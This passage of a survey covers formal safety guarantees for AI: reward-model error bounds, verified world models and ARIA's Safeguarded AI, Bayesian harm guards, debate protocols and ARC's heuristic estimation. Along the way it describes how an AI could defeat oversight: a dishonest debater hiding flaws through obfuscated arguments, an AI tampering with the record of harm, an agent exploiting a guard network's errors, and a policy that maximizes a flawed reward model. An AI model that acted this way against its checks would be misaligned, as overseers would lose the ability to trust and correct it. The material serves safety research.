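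Suppose that one in 10,000 answers in the reward model's data is harmful and worth 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. It scores all other answers correctly, and the best answer is worth 0.9. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001, and a test set of 10,000 answers has a 37 percent chance of containing no harmful ones. But a language model that maximizes the predicted reward will always give a harmful answer, so its regret is 0.9.

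A low enough error does rule this out. If the mean absolute error is ε and every possible answer has a probability of at least p in the data, no answer's score is wrong by more than ε/p. The highest-scoring answer then has a regret of at most 2ε/p. In the example, p is 0.0001, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an error below 0.000005. For long texts, most possible answers have probabilities so small that no realistic error is low enough. AISI asks whether a learner that can't determine the true reward could at least find upper and lower limits on it tight enough to exclude catastrophic actions. For the harmful answer, those limits might be 0 and 1, and an agent that judged answers by their lower limits would avoid it.

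Another approach, called inference-time alignment, leaves the language model unchanged and uses the reward model only to pick the best of several sampled answers. As with quantilization, keeping the number of samples small limits the risk of a harmful answer. If each sample has a 0.01 percent chance of being harmful, the chance that a set of 47 samples contains a harmful answer is at most 0.47 percent.

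Existing theory mostly takes the accuracy of the reward model as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when a system can learn to choose well from labeled answers alone. In their model, each answer is either good or bad. For practically every prompt, the language model gives a good answer with probability at least γ. The learner sees prompts, each with k correctly labeled sample answers. It must then pick a good answer from k samples for a new prompt, with a probability of failure of at most ε.

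The samples must include a good answer, and k = (1/γ) ln(1/ε) samples are enough for that. If one answer in ten is good (γ = 0.1) and the allowed failure rate is 1 percent (ε = 0.01), 47 samples are enough. The learner must also recognize the good answer, and whether it can depends on the class of reward functions it considers. Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension of this class as the largest number of pairs of answers such that, for every way of labeling one answer in each pair good and the other bad, some reward function in the class matches the labels. They prove that learning is possible exactly when this dimension is finite.

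For example, suppose an answer is good if it is shorter than some unknown limit that is the same for all prompts. A longer answer can't be good if a shorter one is bad, so no pair is open and the dimension is zero. The learner can always choose the shortest answer without seeing any labels. If the class contains every possible reward function, the dimension is infinite, because knowing the winners of any number of pairs doesn't help predict the winner of the next. For classes between these extremes, the learner trains a rule for comparing two answers and runs a tournament among the samples.

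The theorem assumes that every label is correct and that the true reward function is in the class, so it fits tasks with an automatic check better than human judgments of harm. It also requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the training prompts. It guarantees only that a finite number of examples is enough and doesn't limit computing time, so it answers the question Kosoy would ask first but leaves both kinds of feasibility open.

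## Guarantees checked against a model of the world

Most of the theorems described so far apply only to a particular learning algorithm. Another line of work bases the guarantee on a system's actions. Engineers write down a model of the system's surroundings and a rule about acceptable outcomes, then check the system's actions against both. The check doesn't depend on how the system chose those actions, so it can cover a neural network that nobody understands.

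*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of approaches and divided the work into three parts. A world model describes what would happen after each action the AI might take. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable and at what level of risk, ideally after public deliberation. A verifier shows, by a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few.

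### A water tank

Suppose an AI manages a town's water tank and decides each hour how much to release, from 0 to 4 units. In the world model, between 1 and 3 units enter the tank each hour, in any pattern. The specification requires the level to stay between 10 and 100 units.

If the level is x and the AI releases r, the level an hour later will be between x + 1 − r and x + 3 − r. The verifier therefore approves a release only if

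x − 97 ≤ r ≤ x − 9.

The AI must release at least 3 units at a level of 100 and can release at most 1 at a level of 10. It always has at least one permitted release at levels from 10 to 100.

The certificate would state that if the level starts between 10 and 100, the hourly inflow stays between 1 and 3, and every release passes the check, then the level stays between 10 and 100 forever. The proof takes a few lines. The guarantee holds for any algorithm, even one optimized to drain the tank, as long as a simple backup controller takes over whenever a proposed release fails the check.

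But the proof covers only the model. If a storm brings 6 units when the tank is full, the tank overflows even at the maximum release. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets the specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in 10,000 per hour, this lower bound is 99.8 percent for a day but only 42 percent for a year. The value of ε has to come from rainfall records or some other evidence.

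The specification is just as narrow. It doesn't mention what happens downstream, so a release that floods a street would pass.

### Levels of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so a 3 on one scale isn't equivalent to a 3 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
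| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few manageable properties | Tests filled in at random from templates |
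| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks linking some human concepts to the world | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using internal states too |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
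| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof that people can read |

The tank's model would be at level 3 if hydrologists had audited it. The tank's specification is also at level 3, and its verifier is at level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. One system can mix levels, such as a rigorous model of a car's sensors and a looser model of pedestrians.

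### Modeling people

Pedestrians are a hard case because an accurate model of human behavior would be extremely complex. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that such a model could also be readable, and note that it would amount to an AGI. They propose specifying a set of possible behaviors for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Appel and Kosoy's incomplete hypotheses similarly leave people's reactions unspecified.

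The set has to be wide enough to include what people really do but narrow enough to leave the system something useful to do. If the model allows that oncoming drivers might swerve at any moment, no speed on a two-lane road is provably safe, but if it rules out swerving, the proof doesn't cover drivers who do. A limit on how often drivers swerve would be a compromise, but someone would have to measure the rate, and it could change once self-driving cars are common. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around such cars as they get used to them.

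Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs are about symbols and so can't give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a version of this general objection. Like Kosoy, they point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions and that a formal model makes them explicit, though the guarantee remains conditional on them. They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can audit, and an AI whose plans work one time in ten could still cause a catastrophe.

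A proof that a program is correct may not cover the hardware it runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. Their proposal would extend the proofs to the sensors and processors, and would require this hardware to reveal any tampering.

### Specifying harm

A natural specification for a chatbot is that it never gives harmful advice. Advice can be harmful because of almost anything about the person who receives it, so this specification needs a very detailed world model. Designers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A simpler stand-in for harm would, like any other definition, have to keep tracking harm when the chatbot is optimized to satisfy it.

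Dalrymple and colleagues see more hope in narrower definitions and in specifying the behavior of the whole system. For example, engineers can define what it means for a car to hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly what it means to recognize one in a camera image. They also expect AI to help, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. Some useful specifications are already within reach, such as requiring that a DNA synthesizer be unable to make any pathogen on a given list. A proof that a synthesizer meets this requirement would be valuable, although it wouldn't cover a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

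A specification also differs from a utility function in that a system must be able to satisfy it completely. Once the tank's level is safely in range, the AI gains nothing under the specification by making the tank even safer. Dalrymple and colleagues want this property because it relieves the pressure to optimize.

### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been working toward guarantees of this kind since mid-2024, in a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI that Dalrymple launched. The program set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped that governments and companies would then agree to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which would first check for such a guarantee. Nine teams started work on applications in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's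 *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

The program has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why it dropped an £18 million plan to fund specialized machine learning. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought that many of the abilities the program needed would soon arrive anyway. ARIA then canceled the planned second phase of applications in physical systems. *Safeguarded AI*, the program's web page, says the reason was that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", which matters because a gatekeeper does little good if people can get equally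 powerful AI without one.

In the program's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, has shifted the program's aim to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The program is building an open-source toolkit that groups of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. It is also putting £22 million into eight projects on secure software and hardware, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The program is due to end in late 2027. It also funded Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", which ARIA's *Funded projects* now marks as closed.

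Software is a good place to start because a program's behavior is much easier to model than a person's. The obstacle has been the labor that proofs require. Ammann reports in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or some 340 lines per person per year. AI is reducing this labor. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote code with a valid proof for 82 percent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

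In these cases, the specification is given or easy to state. Ammann acknowledges that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system remains hard. The new plan also certifies something different. A verified firewall can limit the damage a hostile AI does, but it doesn't show that any AI is safe.

### A guard that learns its world model

Nobody can write the world model by hand for an AI that acts in many settings. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use many hypotheses about the world and weight them by how well they explain the data. Before each action, a guard estimates the chance of harm under the hypotheses that are still plausible and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

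Let w(i) be the posterior probability of hypothesis i given the data, and let h(i) be the chance that the proposed action causes harm if i is true. Let w* and h* be these values for the true hypothesis. The obvious estimate of h* is the average of h(i) weighted by w(i), but this can fall well below h* if w* is small.

One bound assumes that the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The guard finds the hypothesis c with the largest product w(c)h(c) and uses h(c) as its estimate. This means w(c)h(c) ≥ w*h*, where w* and h* are the values for the true hypothesis. With enough data, the true hypothesis becomes the most probable, so w* ≥ w(c) and therefore h(c) ≥ h*. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

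An agent's data aren't independent, since its own actions influence what it sees, and the truth may never become the most probable hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues instead use the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, w* never falls below δp, where p is the prior probability of the truth. It follows that, with the same probability and at every step,

h* ≤ (largest w(i)h(i)) / (δp).

They also prove a stronger bound. Suppose the guard keeps a hypothesis only if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all the more probable ones. If α is less than δp, the truth always stays in this set with probability at least 1 − δ, and then

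h* ≤ largest h(i) in the set.

For example, let p be 1 percent and δ be 5 percent, so that δp is 0.0005, and let α be 0.0004. Suppose three hypotheses remain:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.9% | 1% |
| C | 0.1% | 60% |

The weighted average is 0.25 percent. The guard for independent data picks B and estimates 1 percent. The bound that divides by δp comes to about 200 percent, which rules nothing out. The last guard keeps all three hypotheses and estimates 60 percent, so with a threshold of 5 percent it blocks an action that the first two estimates would allow. If C is true, blocking the action has prevented a likely disaster, but given the data, the probability that C is true is one in a thousand.

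All three bounds require the guard to give the true hypothesis a prior probability above zero. To choose a safe α, designers also need a lower limit on that probability, and nobody knows one for the real world. If that limit were 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ were 5 percent, α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³², and a vast number of far-fetched hypotheses could then block an action. If the guard's hypotheses don't include the true one, it may settle on those that predict the observations best but underestimate the harm.

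The guard needs data about harm, though not a written definition of it, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to produce that data. An AI might also tamper with the record of harm. The hypotheses "harm happened" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well until the first time the record is wrong. With a small enough α, the guard is very likely to keep both hypotheses until then. If tampering counts as harm under the true hypothesis, the guard can block the first attempt.

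### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guards on an artificial slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which of them raise the arm's average reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, which is set at about the best arm's average reward. The agent prefers arms that it expects to give high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guard rejects every arm. They ran each guard for 10,000 episodes.

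A guard with access to the hidden list prevented nearly all explosions when it allowed only a small risk per pull, but not when it allowed 10 percent. A 10 percent risk on every pull gives a 93 percent chance of an explosion over 25 pulls. The guard that used the weighted average prevented all explosions at small thresholds and allowed many at larger ones. The results for the guard with the strongest bound depended heavily on α. It rejected almost every arm when α was near 0, which led to few explosions and little reward, but rejected so few when α was near 1 that explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the weighted-average guard, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

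The theorem guarantees that this guard's estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. For 95 percent confidence, α must be below about 0.00005, and above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate test, when α was large, the estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees. But most of those cases involved fairly safe arms, and for arms with a true risk of 50 percent the guard usually underestimated the danger. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious bound to simple averaging, except in the range where the guard allows very little.

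This problem has only 1,024 hypotheses, so a computer can check them all. A realistic guard would have to approximate the posterior with a neural network, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

### LawZero's predictor

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is developing Scientist AI. The system's central part, the Predictor, could supply the estimates for a guard. It is meant to have no goals that could lead it to distort those estimates. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training an assistant to please people teaches it to care about the effects of what it says, which can give it goals that nobody intended. LawZero trains the Predictor only to model the world accurately, not to act.

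*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from Bengio's team, sets out a formal safety argument for this design. Training pushes the Predictor toward the Bayesian posterior given a set of statements whose context is marked, so that it can distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true". The paper argues that such a Predictor can forecast what agents will do without choosing its outputs to achieve a goal, and that the constraints that make it accurate also penalize coordinated deception. The guarantees concern goals that might arise inside the Predictor, so they don't limit the harm done by an agent that uses its forecasts.

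*AI Safety* (2026) describes how the Predictor would work as a guard. When an agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the benefits, the harms and its own uncertainty, and the system would compare these with safety thresholds set in advance. The paper also proposes independent checks, since the Predictor could be wrong. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction. LawZero reports that Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to continue the work.

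### Single actions and whole lifetimes

Such a guard limits the risk of each action, while a regret bound limits the total loss over an agent's lifetime. The risks of individual actions add up, so keeping the total risk below 1 percent over 1,000 actions would require a threshold of about one in 100,000 per action.

A harmless action can also leave no safe way to continue. Suppose the water tank's valve could release at most 2 units an hour while 3 flowed in. If the level started at 50, a check covering only the next hour could approve 50 releases in a row, after which no release would be safe. The original certificate avoids this by proving that a permitted release is always available. A Bayesian guard would need a definition of harm that includes being left without safe options. Regret in the user's utility function already counts this as a loss.

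The guard only has to predict harm, so it needs much less information about what people want. It can also restrain an agent whose goals nobody trusts, but its guarantee doesn't require the agent to accomplish anything. If the guard rejects all ten arms of the slot machine on the first pull, the episode ends with no explosion and no reward. This satisfies the guarantee, but under a regret bound, all the reward the agent could have earned would count as a loss.

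## Guarantees about training protocols and about explanations of networks

A guard that blocks harmful actions needs data about harm, and people can supply it only for actions they can judge. If an AI writes a large program or a long scientific report, its users may be unable to tell whether the work is sound. Some researchers therefore prove theorems about training protocols in which a weaker judge supervises stronger AIs. Others try to work out from a network's weights how often it will misbehave, or study how much a human and an AI must communicate before they agree about what is good.

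### What a judge can learn from a debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018. Two AIs argue about the answer to a question, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that an honest debater can always lead the judge to a flaw in a dishonest argument.

Complexity theory makes this precise by treating the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. With the help of one AI, the judge can check any answer that has a short proof. For example, it can easily check a proposed solution to a thousand constraints, even if finding one is hard. With two competing AIs, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, if the AIs disagree about whether White can force a win within 20 moves in some board game, the one that says yes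 plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. If White can force a win, the AI playing White can win by playing well, whatever its opponent does.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Suppose the answer is the output of a circuit with about a million (2²⁰) logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate and 3 more to check it.

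All of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can play a perfect game or find any error. Real debaters would be two AIs of similar and limited ability.

### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater with limited power can still hide a flaw where neither side can find it. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments. Suppose x is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to √x into 100 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Exactly one of these subclaims is false. Bob can run a fast test showing that x is not prime, so he knows there is a flaw. To locate it, he would have to factor x, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. If he picks an interval at random, he has a 1 in 100 chance of being right, and Alice then divides that interval in the same way.

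*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) gave protocols in which the honest side needs only limited computing power. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form people could check, which for a large program would mean documenting every line.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but makes Bob's job easier, since he only has to say how likely each subclaim is.

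1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high or too low, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob states probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply a different probability for the claim than he gave before, Alice gains if she named the right direction and loses if she named the wrong one.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 and 3 for it. At the last level, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

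In the factoring example, Bob can give each interval a 1 percent chance of containing the factor, which is consistent with his certainty that x is not prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she very likely picks an interval where Bob is off by only 1 percentage point. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, he is off by 0.01 percentage points, and she earns almost nothing.

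### When an honest argument wins

Because Bob can now doubt everything a little, he could also defeat an honest Alice. To prevent this, her argument has to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most e, the implied probability for the main claim is off by at most ρe.

Suppose Alice offers nine true pieces of evidence for a claim that holds if most of them are true. Bob dishonestly gives the claim a probability of 0.3. To stay consistent, he must assign a 70 percent chance to at least five of the nine being false. Even if he spreads this doubt evenly, the probability he gives to each piece being false must be at least 0.7 × 5/9 = 0.39. So ρ is 9/5, or 1.8, and Bob's error can shrink by at most that factor per level. After four levels it is still at least 0.067, and the human judgment exposes it. The stakes grow by a factor of 1.8 per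 round, so the 0.067 that Alice then gains outweighs the 0.037 she lost through Bob's first estimate.

If the claim instead requires all nine pieces to be true, Bob needs an error of only 0.08 on each, and ρ is 9. For a proof with a thousand necessary steps, ρ is 1,000. The protocol can't distinguish a correct argument of this kind from an obfuscated one. It rejects both, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

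A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the original theorem. The first definition of stability limited Bob's error on each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. This definition excluded the evenly spread doubt in this example, because once four of the first eight pieces have turned out false, Bob must be certain that the ninth is false too.

In the corrected version, let d be the number of levels. An honest Alice who has a ρ-stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. For every strategy Alice might use, there is also a Bob who limits her average earnings over all questions to

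P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as Bob's computing power allows. Lying therefore costs Alice money on average. Suppose that stability and Alice's knowledge each fail on at most 1 percent of questions, and that training comes close enough to an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds. Her answers are then wrong on fewer than 5 percent of questions.

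The theorem says that Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's, but the actual bound is very large. With q subclaims per level and questions n bits long, Bob may have to call Alice's model about

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

times, leaving out constants. For nine subclaims, four levels, a 1,000-bit question and an η that is 1 percent of the honest reward, that comes to 7 × 10¹⁹ calls. The complete argument has only 6,561 claims at its lowest level. In this example, the bound improves on checking all of them only when the argument is at least 45 levels deep. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy by a method that uses the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not that training will find it.

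Training did not find one in an experiment by Guan and Hou (2026). *When Debate Fails* describes how they trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model, one as prover and one as estimator, on questions about long texts. They updated the estimator five times as often as the prover because, in the theory, Bob (the estimator) responds to Alice (the prover). The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the game rewards and what gradient-based training can learn. That may be right, but the small model sometimes failed even to state a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about debates between capable models.

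### A guarantee for every question

The 2025 theorem allows the protocol to fail on particular questions as long as it works on average. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this weakness with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob wins at once if he can show that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim in the same way until it reaches a single claim for a human to judge.

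Bob's random choice is the key step. A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change the verdict. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1 and the sum of all weights, ρ, is as small as possible. He then picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights. If Alice's verdict is wrong, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive set, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even without knowing which ones they are. Complexity theorists call ρ fractional block sensitivity, and it is the same number as in the corrected definition of stability.

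Suppose that Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it. Bob checks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding one that doesn't, so ρ is about 3.9. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single error is enough to make the claim false, and ρ is 50.

Over d levels, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates are enough to catch the claim with 99 percent probability. Each debate takes one human judgment, while checking everything would take 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion. Honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does, except for a small chance that a false claim survives all the debates.

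Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions. In this example, a checker that errs at most 1 percent of the time needs at least about 1,000 judgments. Such protocols therefore still cannot handle arguments in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling these arguments by having the debaters give computer-checked proofs of mathematical claims and debate only the rest.

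Both protocols treat the human's judgments as correct and require a sound rule for combining subclaims. For example, a majority of 99 papers is poor evidence if they all rely on the same faulty data. The 2025 paper showed how to make arguments stable when each subclaim has enough independent evidence, but *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out a related problem, that the debaters can't establish this independence by asking the judge. These theorems also take the debaters' abilities as given. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should center on learning, which would bring it closer to regret bounds.

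### Estimates from a network's weights

A debate tests one answer at a time. Before deploying a network, its developers would also like to know how often it will do something disastrous on untried inputs. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Christiano, wants to estimate this from the network's weights. Proving anything about a large network is usually hopeless, so the center looks for heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs and may be revised when someone notices something new. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) began the program, whose basic rule is to treat quantities as independent until an argument shows how they are related.

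Finding the average output of a very small network shows how this works. The network's inputs, x and y, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One hidden unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same with y. The network outputs the first unit's value minus the second's, or 0 if the difference is negative.

Each hidden unit has a variance of ½ − 1/(2π) = 0.341. If the units are independent, their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682, which is a standard deviation of 0.826. Now treat the difference as if it followed a bell curve. The positive part of a bell curve with mean 0 averages 0.399 times its standard deviation, so the estimate is

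0.399 × 0.826 = 0.33.

The true average is 0.28. Running the network on about 120 random inputs would typically give an equally accurate answer.

Now suppose we learn from the weights that both units take x as input. The presumption of independence no longer holds, the difference has a variance of 0, and the estimate falls to 0, which is correct. A heuristic estimate has to change when a fact like this is discovered, whereas a proof would have remained valid.

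The advantage over sampling is largest for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a network whose output depends on three independent conditions. If each holds for one input in a million, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this probability by running the network would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but estimating the three conditions' probabilities separately takes about 3 million in total. The answer depends heavily on independence. If the second condition held for half of the inputs that met the first, the probability would be 500,000 times as high.

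*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) applies the idea to safety. Let M be the network and C a second network that outputs 1 if M's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. A good enough explanation of both networks would let us estimate the average of C(M(x)), which is the probability of catastrophe on a random input x. We could also use it to estimate the danger of a particular input. But the first estimate is an average over a stated input distribution, so, like a generalization bound, it doesn't cover deployment on a different distribution.

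### Matching random sampling

Early tests on rare outputs had mixed results. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the center's work, reports that methods using the network's internals beat plain sampling. The best results came from importance sampling, which searches for inputs likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for having favored them. This resembles ordinary adversarial testing, and the search can miss dangerous inputs.

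The center then turned to simpler networks and a more specific goal. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* states the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for any network architecture and any degree of precision, some method of reasoning from the weights does at least as well as random sampling. Performance here means average accuracy over networks with random weights.

The best evidence for it comes from wide networks. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the center reports estimating the average output of random networks without running them. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network made of successive layers.) For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. One likely reason is that a sum of many units is much closer to a bell curve than a sum of two. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations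 of random products* describes the center's methods that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, including estimating how many solutions a random set of constraints has.

The methods for wide networks break down as the number of layers grows, according to AIcrowd, which runs a public contest with the center on this problem. One contest entry from August 2026, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch*, did best by combining an estimate from the weights with random sampling, in a ratio of three to one. On 100 random networks with 16 layers, this lowered the error by about 25 percent compared with the baseline.

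Trained networks are harder still. The center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks. For one with only 432 parameters, the center would consider even matching sampling a major breakthrough. Success on random networks may not carry over to trained ones, because training selects very unusual weights. Safety also depends on the particular network a developer deploys. An average over random networks is little help in assessing a network in which training has produced a rare, harmful behavior. Nobody yet has a general way to tell when an explanation omits such a behavior.

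### How much communication agreement takes

Debates and heuristic arguments both need someone to say which outputs are bad. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much humans and AIs must communicate to agree on such things. Suppose there are N agents and M objectives, each of which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every state of some task. The agents start with different priors and different information, and exchange messages. They agree if, for every objective f and every pair of agents A and R,

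P(|E_A[f] − E_R[f]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where E_A[f] is the value that A expects after all the messages.

Earlier results assumed that the agents share a prior. Robert Aumann proved that rational agents who share a prior, and know each other's estimates, can't disagree. Scott Aaronson showed that two of them need only about 1/(δε²) messages to agree approximately, however many states there are. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 200,000. Humans and AIs can't count on sharing a prior, so Nayebi drops the assumption. He proves that the agents can agree after a number of messages of order

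MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

where D is the largest number of states in any task. For two agents and one objective, this is D plus about 4 million. If 100 yes-or-no features describe a state, D is about 10³⁰, and the guarantee is useless in practice.

The lower bound is much smaller. Nayebi shows that for some objectives, any communication method needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits to succeed. In his hard case, each agent knows one number and the objective depends on their sum. If an agent sends only t bits about its number, the chance of agreement is at most 2ε × 2^t. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, two agents therefore need at least 6 bits per objective.

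A million unrelated objectives then require about 700 kilobytes, which a computer can handle easily but a person would take a long time to type. With 2¹⁰⁰ objectives, agreement is impossible even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. This rules out aligning an AI by settling an exponentially long list of unrelated questions one at a time. It doesn't rule out a short list, such as the five utility functions in Nayebi's own design for corrigible agents, or a long list of related objectives in which agreement on some helps to settle the others. The lower bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so it leaves open whether agreement in a complicated world has to be slow.

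The factor N² is doubtful. Nayebi's proof adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, but one message can serve many pairs. In his example, 100 agents could pass a running total down a line and then pass the final total back. They would all agree to within 0.01 after about 3,800 bits, whereas adding up the pairs gives about 27,600. The dependence on the number of objectives doesn't have this problem.

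The agents in these theorems are rational, send honest messages and know what kinds of information the others have. When Nayebi allows for noise and limited computing power, the time his guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of states, agents and objectives. Agreement is also weaker than alignment, because a human and an AI can agree on an estimate that is wrong, and an AI that understands an objective perfectly may still not pursue it.

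### Six kinds of guarantee compared

| Approach | What the guarantee is about | Form | Main assumption | What researchers have proved | What stands between it and a deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bounds | Utility an agent loses over its lifetime | Worst case over a class, or average over a prior | Some hypothesis in the class is true, and the world has no traps or an advisor avoids them | Near-optimal rates for small worlds; vanishing regret with traps, given a suitable advisor | No feasible algorithm for a class rich enough for the real world; learning the user's utility |
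| Debate | Correctness of an AI's answers | Average over questions (2025), or high probability on every question (2026) | A stable argument exists, the honest debater knows it, and human judgments are correct | Honesty wins; matching lower bound on the number of judgments | Training that reaches the equilibrium; human error; arguments in which every step matters |
| Heuristic arguments | How often a network behaves in a given way | Estimate, which new arguments can change | Quantities are independent unless an argument shows otherwise | Better accuracy than sampling on wide random networks | Deep networks and trained networks, even tiny ones |
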